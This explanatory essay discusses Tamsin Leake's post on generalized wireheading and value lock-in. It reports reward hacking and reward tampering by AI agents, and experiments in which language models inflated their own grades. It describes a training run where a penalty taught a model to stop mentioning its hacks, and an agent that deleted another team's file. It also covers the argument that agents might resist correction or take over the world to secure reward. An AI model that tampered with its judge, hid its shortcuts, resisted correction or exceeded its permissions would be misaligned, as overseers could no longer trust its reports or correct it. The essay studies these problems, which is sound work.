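# Tamsin Leake's "Generalized Wireheading": Goals That Are Met by Changing the Judge

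## What does the post claim?

Generalized wireheading is a fault in goals that someone can meet by changing whatever judges success, without doing what the goal was for. The term comes from Tamsin Leake, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want). She published a short post about it in late 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. Leake finds the fault in AIs that run on rewards, in some people, and in philosophies whose whole aim is a satisfied society. As a remedy, she proposes letting the idealized values of people alive now govern the future, and she accepts the unpopular name for this, value lock-in.

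The post is an informal essay of about six hundred words, all in lower case, with no definitions, theorems or experiments. It does not discuss formal goals (goals written entirely in mathematics), which became the focus of Leake's later work.

Leake wrote under the name carado, and the post most likely dates from the last three months of 2022. It quotes the title of an essay published on 25 July of that year, and the activity log of *Wireheading*, the LessWrong forum's index page for the topic, places it between posts that LessWrong dates to 2 October and 20 December. Leake later described herself on her forum profile as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a European non-profit that works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents and goals are. Its main project at launch was QACI, Leake's proposal for a formal goal. The post came before Orthogonal's launch, since carado (2023),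 in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, still called the organization recently announced on 5 May 2023.

### Rats, rewards and AIXI

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a bar to push. According to Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, each push sent current through a wire to the reward center of the rat's brain. This directly produced activity that would normally come from food or water, and the rats kept pushing.

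AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?* explains wireheading in both animals and machines using an imaginary counter in an agent's head. The counter determines how satisfied the agent is with its situation, and it normally rises when the agent achieves its goals. If something raises the counter directly, the agent becomes very satisfied without getting any closer to its goals.

Writers on LessWrong use "wireheading" narrowly to mean artificial stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure. They also use it more widely for any method that produces "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the thing people value. The LessWrong entry gives cocaine and gambling as everyday examples. It also cites some evidence that reward and pleasure are different, so the current may only have driven the rats to continue, without making them happy.

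The machine version of wireheading arises in reinforcement learning, a way of building AI systems by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes an action, then receives an observation of what happened and a number called the reward signal. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that estimates how much dirt is on the floor. The designers want a clean floor, but the learning process receives only the number, which the robot can raise by cleaning the floor or by putting a cloth over the camera. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) defines wireheading as an agent manipulating the measurement process rather than optimizing the task. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the incentive to shortcut the reward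 sensor as a basic obstacle to using reinforcement learning for very intelligent agents.

Leake's own example of a reinforcement learner is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter described mathematically. In each round, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced all the observations and rewards it has received so far, given the actions it took. Each program is a guess about how the world works. AIXI gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler guesses count for more. It then uses the weighted programs to predict the total reward from each plan of action, up to some distant horizon. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and repeats the calculation. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine what each of them will output. Theorists still use AIXI to model what a reward-maximizer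 would do if intelligence were no constraint.

AIXI chooses actions to maximize the predicted sum of rewards. The calculation has no separate term for what the designers meant the reward to track, such as clean floors or human happiness.

### The argument in Leake's order

Leake begins by claiming that many systems "want" to seize their reward signal and maximize it. The claim requires only that seizing the signal would count as success by the system's own standard, so it can apply to a machine without feelings.

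Leake says some people want the same for themselves, because they hold, or believe they hold, a single basic value, which is to be satisfied. She allows that such a person might keep this view after careful reflection, in which case the electrode would not be a mistake for them. Other people have values about what actually happens in the world. A parent with such values wants their child to be safe, and would refuse a pill that merely made them certain of it. Leake insists, in a parenthesis, that values of this sort are both possible and meaningful. Her remedy depends on this claim, since its aim is a future that goes a certain way rather than a feeling that it has.

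She then turns to AI with a thought experiment. Someone builds a function that looks at the amount of happiness in the world and continuously rewards an AI by that amount. Leake argues that the AI will either bring about what makes the function return its highest value or replace the function with a constant that always returns the maximum, whichever is easier. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the function returns values from 0 to 100 and the world now scores 60. Better medicine and an end to poverty might raise the score to 75 after decades of work. Changing one line of code would raise it to 100 the same day and keep it there. An agent that ranks plans by total reward would put changing the code first. If engineers guarded the function so well that trying to change it would lose the agent more reward than it could gain, the agent would rank the decades of work first instead.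 On Leake's account, the AI's good conduct would depend on which route was easier, and increasing happiness would matter to it only as one route to reward.

The agent may not even come to understand that its designers meant happiness. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent left to work out what pleased its designers may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this.

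Leake notes in a parenthesis that an AI with its reward stuck at the maximum may not sit still and leave everyone else alone. If it reasons about consequences, it may observe that taking over the world makes still more future reward likely, and then it will take over the world. She does not explain why, but people could switch the machine off or restore the original reward function, and the power supply could fail. Each of these would end the stream of reward, and an agent with control of its surroundings could prevent them all. Leake says only that people cannot "necessarily" count on wireheading to stop an AI of this kind, which leaves open that some wireheaded AIs would be harmless.

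Leake then narrows the claim. She quotes the title of "Reward is not the optimization target", a July 2022 essay by Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout. Turner's point concerns learned policies, the systems that reinforcement learning produces. Reward shapes such a system during training by strengthening whatever computations led to high scores, but the finished system need not have reward as its goal, just as a person shaped by praise need not care only about praise. Leake agrees about AIs that are trained with rewards and then deployed without the reward mechanism. Her claim covers agents that people continue to reward and train after deployment, and she presents even this narrower claim as something she thinks is true, not something she has shown.

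After covering ideas that LessWrong's readers knew well, Leake makes her own extension of the word "wireheading" to social ideals. She says that people with certain "bad philosophical perspectives", which she does not name, aim for a society where everyone is as satisfied as possible with how things are, and do not notice how easily this goal can go astray. A society can close the gap between what people want and what they have by changing the world or by changing the people. Leake gives two possible results of changing the people: a society where everyone wants to do nothing all day, and one where each person is individually wireheaded. Both would score perfectly on satisfaction. She calls the inhabitants "zombies", meaning very easily satisfied wireheaded people, not the zombies of philosophy, who behave normally but have no inner experience.

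The older worry about a world of wireheads was about pleasure. LessWrong describes a civilization "blissing out" while robots feed and maintain it, with maximum happiness but no art, love or scientific discovery. Leake's version is broader because it does not depend on bliss. A theory that counts only whether people get what they want, not how much pleasure they feel, is also vulnerable to wireheading if someone can change what they want.

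Leake argues that history has not turned everyone into a zombie only by happenstance, so the objection that nothing like this has ever happened gives no assurance about the future. To be sure of avoiding that outcome, she says, people have to avoid putting into practice a philosophy that zombies would satisfy best. She thinks people do want to avoid it, because they generally would like the future to be interesting, with things going on in it.

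### The remedy

Leake's answer to all these cases is to "bite the bullet of value lock-in". Lock-in usually means that one set of values steers the future permanently, and most people who use the term are describing a danger. Leake accepts the permanence, but only for meta-values, which are values about how other values should change. Somebody today might have no opinion about what music people should love in three hundred years, but still care a lot whether they came to love it by listening or because a company adjusted their brains. Leake claims that people have preferences of this kind even about values that they expect and want to change.

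The values she has in mind are also idealized. She refers to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. She thinks this extrapolated version of present values should determine "all of the future light-cone", meaning everything that events here and now can still affect. She considers the idea well embodied by past-user satisfaction, the proposal that an AI should satisfy its user as that user was at a fixed past time.

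Leake argues that permanent rule by one generation's values would not be as rigid as it sounds, because the arrangement "recursively takes care of everything". If people alive now would, on reflection, want later generations to develop in ways nobody planned, that wish is already among the governing values, so the future will contain unplanned development. Likewise, randomness would be included deliberately, wherever it ought to be, and would no longer occur because nobody was in control.

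Leake says present values happen to be fairly cosmopolitan, so people who hold them also want future people to be largely satisfied. She thinks future people's satisfaction matters because present values include it, whereas the view she attacks treats satisfaction as the foundation, whatever the satisfied people want. Her position therefore leaves room to object, on the basis of present values, to filling the world with creatures whose wants someone has altered to make them easy to satisfy. Leake has since applied the same reasoning to much smaller groups. If someone wants humanity's values satisfied, then satisfying that person's own values results in satisfying humanity's.

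### The argument in premises

Leake discusses individual cases but never states the general rule that connects them. Premises 1 and 2 below are a reconstruction of that rule. The last clause of premise 7 is also a reconstruction, based on what seems to be her reason for favoring a past person's values as a standard.

1. Some goals consist in getting a favourable verdict from a judge that is itself part of the world: a reward signal, a feeling of satisfaction, or the wants of whatever people exist.
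2. Anyone able to alter the judge can meet such a goal by altering it, and a capable agent that pursues only the verdict will do so whenever that is the easier way.
3. An AI that continues to receive reward after deployment pursues a goal of this kind.
4. So does a society that aims only at the greatest possible satisfaction of its members, whoever they turn out to be.
5. It is easier to produce people who are content with little than to satisfy people who want a great deal, so the natural end point of that aim is a world of zombies, and only luck has prevented it so far.
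6. People alive now do not want such a world.
7. People alive now do have meta-values that they want to guide the whole future, including the ways in which their other values change, and nothing that happens later can alter what those meta-values were.
8. Therefore the idealized meta-values of people alive now should govern the future, and the satisfaction of whoever exists later should count only as far as those meta-values call for it.

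## Is it one failure or several?

Leake uses the word "wireheading" for a reward-driven AI that rewrites its reward function, a person who wants only to feel satisfied, and a society that has made its members easy to please. The three belong together if they have the same cause. In the AI's case, the cause is simple enough to express in numbers.

### When replacing the reward function pays

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.7 per step for honest work, such as cleaning floors. It can also break into the program that computes its reward and make it return 1 at every step, whether or not the floors are clean. The agent loses 6 units of reward, once, when it breaks in. Over n steps, honest work yields 0.7n and breaking in yields n − 6. Breaking in yields more when 0.3n is greater than 6, so an agent that plans more than 20 steps ahead will do it.

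Designers could make the judge harder to replace. If replacing it used up 30 units of reward, the agent would break even at 100 steps, and an agent with a longer horizon would still do it. A credible threat of shutdown works better. If a failed attempt ends all reward and an attempt succeeds with probability p, trying to replace the judge yields pn − 6 on average over n steps. That can exceed the 0.7n from honesty only if p is above 0.7, so an agent less likely to succeed gets more reward by staying honest at every horizon. The protection can fail once the agent improves enough to push p above 0.7.

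A different agent predicts what the floors will look like under each plan and scores the result with its current reward function. After a replacement, the new function would give 1 for doing nothing, so the agent would presumably stop cleaning. The current function gives dirty floors 0, so the replacement plan scores −6. Even if the agent kept cleaning as before, replacement would score 0.7n − 6, always 6 less than cleaning without replacing the function.

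| Steps planned | Honest work | Replacement, adding up future rewards | Replacement, by the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | −6 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | −6 |
| 100 | 70 | 94 | −6 |

The two agents are equally able and know the same facts, including that the break-in would work. They differ only in which function they apply to the future.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, state the contrast formally. They write the reward at step k as R(Sₖ; Θₖ), where Sₖ is the state of the world and Θₖ is the setting of the reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the sum of these terms, so it can gain by changing either the world or Θ. Their remedy, which they trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, holds Θ at its present value in every term. In their example, an agent gets +1 for each diamond it brings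 to a goal area and −1 for each rock, and it can flip the sign of either reward by walking onto a tile. With one diamond and three rocks available, an agent that leaves the rewards unchanged and brings only the diamond gets 1. An agent that flips the reward for rocks and brings everything gets 4, although the result is worth −2 by the original function.

For the remedy to work, the agent must be able to look up the reward for any imagined state without visiting it. It must also handle the possibility that later versions of itself will follow a different reward function. An agent that takes this possibility into account has a reason to preserve its current function, and will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent that ignores it has no reason to tamper or resist correction, but it may start a process that nobody can stop. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the agent starts one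 that makes diamonds, even though it can foresee that its user will want only a million.

### The delusion box

Scoring by the present function does not stop the agent from putting a cloth over the camera. If the function takes camera images as input, a picture of a clean floor gets full marks even from the present function. Everitt and Hutter therefore distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. They add a third case, in which the agent tampers with the feedback of the people who train the function.

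Ring and Orseau had already studied inputs in their 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent, and the agent can program it to replace whatever the world sends with anything it likes. They gave the box to four agents modeled on AIXI, which differ in what they try to maximize.

The reinforcement learner programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It does this at the latest when its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.7, the threshold is about 77%. The goal-seeking agent, which receives no reward, counts its goal as reached when its observations match a certain pattern, and it uses the box to display that pattern. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so it needs very little confidence that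 the box exists. If faking the pattern takes 3 steps and earning it takes 10, a 1 in 128 chance is enough.

An agent that tries to predict its inputs sets the box to produce predictable ones. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world behind the box by getting back what it put in. Ring and Orseau argue for these results, with proofs where they could give them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an ideal version that already knows its environment.

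The goal-seeker is the important case for Leake's wider use of the word, because a picture satisfies it even though it has no reward signal to seize. Its goal refers to what it observes. Leake makes a similar distinction between people who want to be satisfied and people who want certain things to happen. Ring and Orseau's results also support her warning that a wireheaded AI may be dangerous. They let the environment alter the agent's code and found that, under some simplifying conditions, the best possible reinforcement learner with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

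An agent may fail to learn from its rewards that the right goal is about floors and not images. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the reward itself is the goal. Every reward for a clean floor fits two readings equally well: clean floors are good, or high numbers are good. If the agent covers the camera to test which is right, the number goes up, as the second reading predicts.

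Their agent is idealized and must learn its goal from what it observes. An irrefutable reading leads to tampering only under further assumptions. The agent must give that reading serious weight from the start, expect to lose little by running the experiment, and be able to reach the equipment that delivers the reward. It must also look far enough ahead for tampering to be worthwhile. In the floor-cleaning example, an agent with a 10-step horizon does not. Cohen and colleagues consider short horizons, imitation of people, risk aversion and other ways to avoid tampering, and have concerns about each.

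### Does training with reward make an agent want reward?

Theorists defined all these agents to pursue reward, observations or knowledge, but a trained neural network may pursue something else. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one, and he doubts that training usually produces such an agent.

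In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the AI was computing just before, which was mostly about trash. Later the AI learns what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen the AI's tendency to press it, but no thought about the button has ever been rewarded, so the AI has no particular reason to care about pressing it. If it cares about trash, it can foresee that a future self devoted to the button would put less trash away, so it will leave the button alone. The agent that scores plans by its present function reasons the same way. Turner in effect expects ordinary training to produce such an agent without anyone designing it.

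Some theorems guarantee that a learner will arrive at whatever behavior earns the most reward, including tampering. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. He answers that evolution selected people for spreading their genes but did not make that their aim.

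Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that has AIXI as its limit. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without having it plan with a model of the world. But Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, holds that human intelligence comes from model-based learning within a lifetime. If Byrnes is right, Turner's restricted claim does not cover one of his main illustrations, that people usually do not wirehead.

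Leake accepts Turner's point for AIs whose rewards have stopped, but makes an exception for AIs that people continue to reward and train. This exception does not really answer Turner, because his argument is about what a reward does to an agent when it arrives, and a reward has the same effect after a year of deployment as on the first day of training. For example, if a deployed robot still gets rewards for putting trash away, those rewards still strengthen its trash-related habits.

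Continued training does add a danger. If the robot ever hits the button by accident, the next update makes it more likely to do so again, and the habit can keep growing as long as training continues. Turner acknowledges this risk for early training and advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. So an agent in continued training can learn to wirehead, but that is a much weaker claim than Leake's, which is that such agents want to. Her exception may also be too narrow, since an agent that learned in training to plan for reward could keep that aim after the rewards end.

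### Evidence from language models

In a November 2025 study, Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model can easily control its own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used a policy-gradient method, the kind that Turner's essay covers. In the first condition, the reward was an outside score of the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

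The effect was largest on summaries. With outside scoring, Llama's reward and accuracy both ended near 0.20. When its own grade was the reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. The average gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.20 on film reviews, where right answers are clearer. But the gap on summaries was about 0.55 even when the grade did not affect the reward, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence without any incentive. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

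Africa and Ting also prove that an ideal reward-maximizer would behave this way. If an action that secures a reward of 1 is always available, and honest work earns at most r on average, then tampering is better by at least 1 − r whenever the agent has to choose. With r at 0.7, the difference is at least 0.3, as in the floor-cleaning example, but with nothing subtracted for breaking in.

The experiment shows that reward can shape a model's behavior. When a model's reward was the grade it gave itself, it had to write a grade in every round, so training could reinforce high grades as soon as one appeared. The results would have been the same whether the model wanted reward or had only learned the habit of writing high numbers. To tell which, an experimenter would have to put the model in an unfamiliar setting and offer it a choice between reward and a finished task, as Turner's definition requires.

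A little evidence comes from much larger systems. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried in rare cases during training to game its grading, though it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. The gaming is closer to what Leake describes, because the model was still in training and directed its efforts at the judge. It may have been pursuing reward itself, or trying to pass the task after learning that pleasing a grader is how to pass. OpenAI's term "metagaming" covers both motives, since it refers to any reasoning by a model about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of it.

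Training can also distort a model's written reasoning, so the reasoning may not reveal the model's motive. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while its use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model not to mention shortcuts, so the lack of any mention was not evidence of what the model was doing or what it wanted.

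Rates of cheating are also a poor guide to motive. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. The count includes tampering with the scorer, but also an agent that freed space in a shared cache by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, which did harm but did not change the judge. The gap between the two models does suggest that how developers train a model matters a great deal, and that using rewards does not automatically lead to cheating.

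### Drifting values and narrow channels

One commenter on Leake's post doubted that her cases belong together. The commenter saw wireheading as a problem of embeddedness, meaning that the agent is part of the world it acts on and so can act on its own parts. AIXI's calculation treats the agent as if it were outside the world and exchanged signals with it, and an agent that reasons this way while running on a real computer is vulnerable to wireheading. The commenter argued that values that drift towards easy contentment have "a completely different causal story", since only an agent that represents itself as part of the world could have preferences about what its values become, whether it prefers contentment or has meta-values that rule it out.

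The commenter is right that an agent can't tamper with a judge it can't reach. But embeddedness only makes tampering possible. Both floor-cleaning agents are embedded, and one of them chooses not to tamper. An agent has a motive to tamper when its goal counts the verdicts of whatever judge exists later.

Drift can happen without such a motive. Suppose each generation wants 2% less than its parents did and never notices. After 50 generations, people want about 36% of what their ancestors wanted and are much easier to satisfy. An agent that scores plans by its present values would refuse to bring this about, but that would not stop a change that no one has decided on. Someone would have to guard the present values actively, as Everitt and Hutter's agent does when it foresees changes to its own reward function. That agent is the closest technical analogue of Leake's value lock-in, and it resists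 correction for the same reason that it resists tampering.

Leake's contented society could therefore come about in two ways. A government or an AI might set out to maximize satisfaction and find it easier to alter people than to serve them. It would then be doing what the first floor-cleaning agent does. This closely matches Everitt and Hutter's feedback tampering, in which an agent manipulates its user into approving. Or a culture might drift into contentment without anyone aiming for it. Both routes would lead to the same end state, and it would be judged by the same standard, the approval of whoever exists at the end. But they would have different causes and would have to be prevented in different ways, if they could be prevented at all.

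Even the deliberate version fits the word "wireheading" awkwardly. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI told to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, takes over the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but it would really raise the pressure, and Armstrong does not count it as a clear case of wireheading. He limits the word to an agent that manipulates a "narrow measurement channel", one much smaller than the thing it measures, instead of moving towards the goal. He admits the boundary is blurred, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet.

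Putting an electrode in one person's brain is a narrow change in this sense. Changing what a whole population wants is as large a change as making everyone better off, so it is closer to the carbon dioxide example than to the barometer example.

Armstrong also notes that whether something counts as wireheading depends on what someone intended. If the designers wanted a high score and did not care how the AI got it, an AI that gets one by any means has done its job. The same applies to Leake's person who, even after reflection, wants only to feel satisfied. A philosopher who thinks only satisfaction matters can likewise argue that the contented society has achieved its goal. The robot's designers, by contrast, wanted clean floors and can point to the dirty ones. Leake has to argue that satisfaction was a proxy for something else, such as an interesting future, which her opponents deny. The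 comparison with AI supports her point about how easily someone could reach universal satisfaction by altering people, but it cannot show that doing so would be a mistake.

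## Should present values govern the future?

Leake rejects the contented society because people alive now do not want it. Suppose each member of a society has ten wants, and the society satisfies six of them. Better medicine and housing might satisfy three more, raising satisfaction to 90%. A drug that removes the four unsatisfied wants would leave six out of six, or 100%. Anyone who aims only at the highest percentage should hand out the drug. Counting satisfied wants instead would not help for long, because a second drug could give everyone a thousand new wants for things already plentiful, such as air.

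Leake would score both plans by the wants people have before they take the drug. The drug leaves four of those wants unsatisfied, so medicine and housing score higher.

Leake's conclusion goes further than her example requires. Someone could condemn the drug because they think friendship and knowledge are good whatever anyone wants, or only because they object to altering people without their consent. Neither reason commits them to letting present values govern the whole future. Leake also needs the view that what ought to happen depends on what people value now, and Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains it, a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealized version of themselves would want. The question keeps its meaning even if people change. If everyone came to want murder, it would still be wrong in the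 sense meant by people who condemn it now.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist thinks that only how lives feel ultimately matters. If the contented people feel wonderful, none of them suffers or misses what their ancestors had. The only people who object will not be there, and their distaste seems a poor reason to make anyone's life feel worse.

The comparison with machines does not trouble hedonists either. BLTC Research (1999), a group that wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, argues that a reward-hacking AI goes wrong because its reward is a proxy that no longer corresponds to anything of value. Hedonists consider pleasure valuable in itself, not a proxy for something else.

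BLTC Research also argues that people could be very happy without becoming zombies. It proposes changing human genes to raise the set-point, the level around which a person's mood rises and falls, while leaving the ability to think intact. People would still have better and worse days. QRI's *Wireheading Done Right* defends something closer to wireheading, as long as people also systematically explore possible states of consciousness.

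These proposals show that a blissful future could also be interesting, but a hedonist has no lasting reason to insist that it be. A hedonist can value thinking and choosing only because they help to produce pleasure, since hedonism is false if they matter for their own sake. That reason for keeping them ends once machines can produce more pleasure without them. A consistent hedonist should therefore accept blissful idleness if nothing else feels better, and treat Leake's dislike of it as a prejudice.

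Leake has no argument to refute the hedonist, since she only reports what people want. Under her scheme, the hedonist's idealized wishes would count along with everyone else's and lose only if enough other people still disagreed.

### Locking in a method

To idealize values, Leake relies on coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it if they had known there was no orange juice. Yudkowsky extends this kind of guess to what a person would want if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. An AI following CEV would work out such wishes for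 everyone now alive and act where those wishes agree.

People will not agree about everything. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that "coherent" only identifies the wishes the AI should act on. Where people's wishes differ, the AI should keep acceptable options open. Nearly everyone would object to a machine turning them into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

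How strongly people feel counts as well as how many they are, so a minority that cares a great deal about animals could outweigh a majority that cares little either way. But the rules for weighing wishes can fail badly. Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in a version where representatives of different values bargain and, if they reach no deal, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for not building hell. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

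If CEV worked, it would lock in much less than a list of present opinions would. An example on Arbital has ancient Greeks programming a superintelligent AI. If they had programmed it with their own opinions, they would have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. They could instead have told it to follow whatever changes in their moral beliefs would come from learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding themselves better. Similarly, two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million could agree on an AI that weighs evidence properly, though neither would accept one programmed with the other's figure. A commenter on Flint's *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* (2022) also argues against writing down what goodness is for an AI to pursue, because anyone who did so successfully would be taking over the world with their own values.

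A method for extrapolating values still contains values. A devout Greek might regard faith lost through argument as corrupted, and want the AI to shield believers from clever talk. Choosing a rule that favors argument means rejecting his view before the AI has extrapolated anything.

### Refusing a permanent ruler

Several people who commented on *generalized wireheading* rejected lock-in even in this form. One suggested that favoring complexity and exploration would bring most of the same benefits, because it would avoid "tiling", which means filling the universe with copies of one thing. This would rule out Leake's zombies, since a world where everyone does nothing all day is about as uniform as a world can be. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which mostly avoided the delusion box, gives the idea some technical support. But random noise is complex by some measures, and a world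 could contain an enormous variety of tortures. Someone would need values to decide which kinds of complexity are worth having. The commenter claimed only "most" of the benefits, but the missing ones include ensuring that a varied world is a good one.

Another commenter refused outright: "there should never be a singleton, regardless of its values." A singleton is one agent or institution with final control over the world. The commenter did not feel wise enough to be the world's eternal dictator. This is a strong point about mistakes, because whoever designs a permanent ruler may get something wrong that nobody would then have the power to correct. Leake has written elsewhere that she thinks an AI will most likely become a singleton, and that an aligned one would make deliberate decisions about the future where competition would otherwise have settled it. Her answer assumes that the AI is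 aligned, while the commenter worries about what happens if its makers are wrong about that.

A mistake in present values could last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, concludes that once AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, an institution could preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital copies would protect the values from damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 3 in a million. AI staff would not age, and an institution without rivals could watch for new ones. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended values and keep them from shifting as it learns, and they do not claim that such an institution is likely.

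Preventing a singleton forever would itself take a lasting rule. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the society has a 37% chance of staying out for 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of staying out for 5,000. They suggest that an institution might resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. A ban on singletons could work this way. It would lock in far less than Leake proposes, since several powers could enforce it against one another and people could go on disagreeing about what the future is for. But it would still be permanent, and most of the people it bound would be born after it was chosen.

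In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as permanent institutions of roughly this kind. They think choosing good institutions matters more than choosing a final state for the world. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing the best policy. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a lasting lock-in is likely, because Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No institution has ever had such dominance, and elections, individual rights and the separation of powers help to prevent it.

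To compare the two approaches, they imagine a small group with good morals that seizes power and aims for a future half as good as the best possible one. If it has a 20% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, the expected result is 10% of the best possible value. A liberal society certain to reach 45% is a much better bet. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to Leake's remedy, which is worth little if nobody is likely to extrapolate values correctly. Goldstein and Salib would let an AI that had reflected on humanity's behalf argue for its conclusions in public, with no special power to impose them. They concede that it might struggle to persuade anyone.

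Leake's original objection also applies to Goldstein and Salib's proposal, because the results of markets and elections depend on the preferences of whoever exists later. They mostly measure welfare by preferences, and argue that markets could serve people well even after a value lock-in. But a market could be perfectly efficient even if all its customers had taken a drug that made them want only air. Goldstein and Salib recognize that democracy has a similar weakness. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create enough voters to win. They suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. These rules would let people today restrict how the future electorate may change, so the rules are meta-values in Leake's sense.

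### Would a frozen ethic be a loss?

One commenter was horrified by the idea of a social ethic "frozen in time", and asked what would happen if people later stopped wanting the arrangement. The commenter noted how radically values had changed in the last 100 years and hoped that future ethics would vastly exceed today's. Someone writing in lower case, the style of Leake's post, conceded in reply that past societies had failed to align the present one with their values. People today are glad of that because they like their own values, the respondent wrote, but their ancestors would be upset, and it is now our turn to want the future to match our values. The respondent added that people in the past might have agreed with us on reflection, just as people today would probably reject the meat industry if they reflected on it.

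The ancient Greeks could have used the first part of this defense equally well. Any generation could use it to justify locking in its own values, but it gives later generations no reason to welcome that. The second part is more promising, but it depends on why values changed. If the Greeks stopped valuing glorious death in battle because they learned more and argued better, an AI following their extrapolated values would have ended up somewhere near ours, and lock-in would have done little harm. If their values merely drifted, the AI would have continued to promote such battles. Present people would then still have a reason to prevent future drift, but they could no longer describe the changes that led to their own values as progress.

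The commenter's hope for a better ethic is also a present value, so CEV would take it into account. CEV would offer less protection against a flaw that reflection fails to remove. Later generations might have noticed such a flaw, but they would not be in charge.

The lower-case reply also says that terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, should control how their other values change. This is hard to apply if people do not have a separate set of terminal values. Finnveden and colleagues observe that humans seem to store their values across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, which new experiences can alter. For example, someone may value honesty partly because it makes trust possible and partly for itself. Under the reply's rule, honesty could disappear from a future with perfect lie detectors if it is only a means, but must stay forever if it is terminal.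 The person may never have decided which it is, and might answer differently depending on which arguments they heard first.

Leake's own version requires less, because people can have meta-values without knowing which of their values are terminal. Some cases are still hard, such as whether to accept a change in values caused by a very persuasive AI that tells people only true things. The fuzzier the meta-values are, the more the outcome depends on whoever designs the extrapolation.

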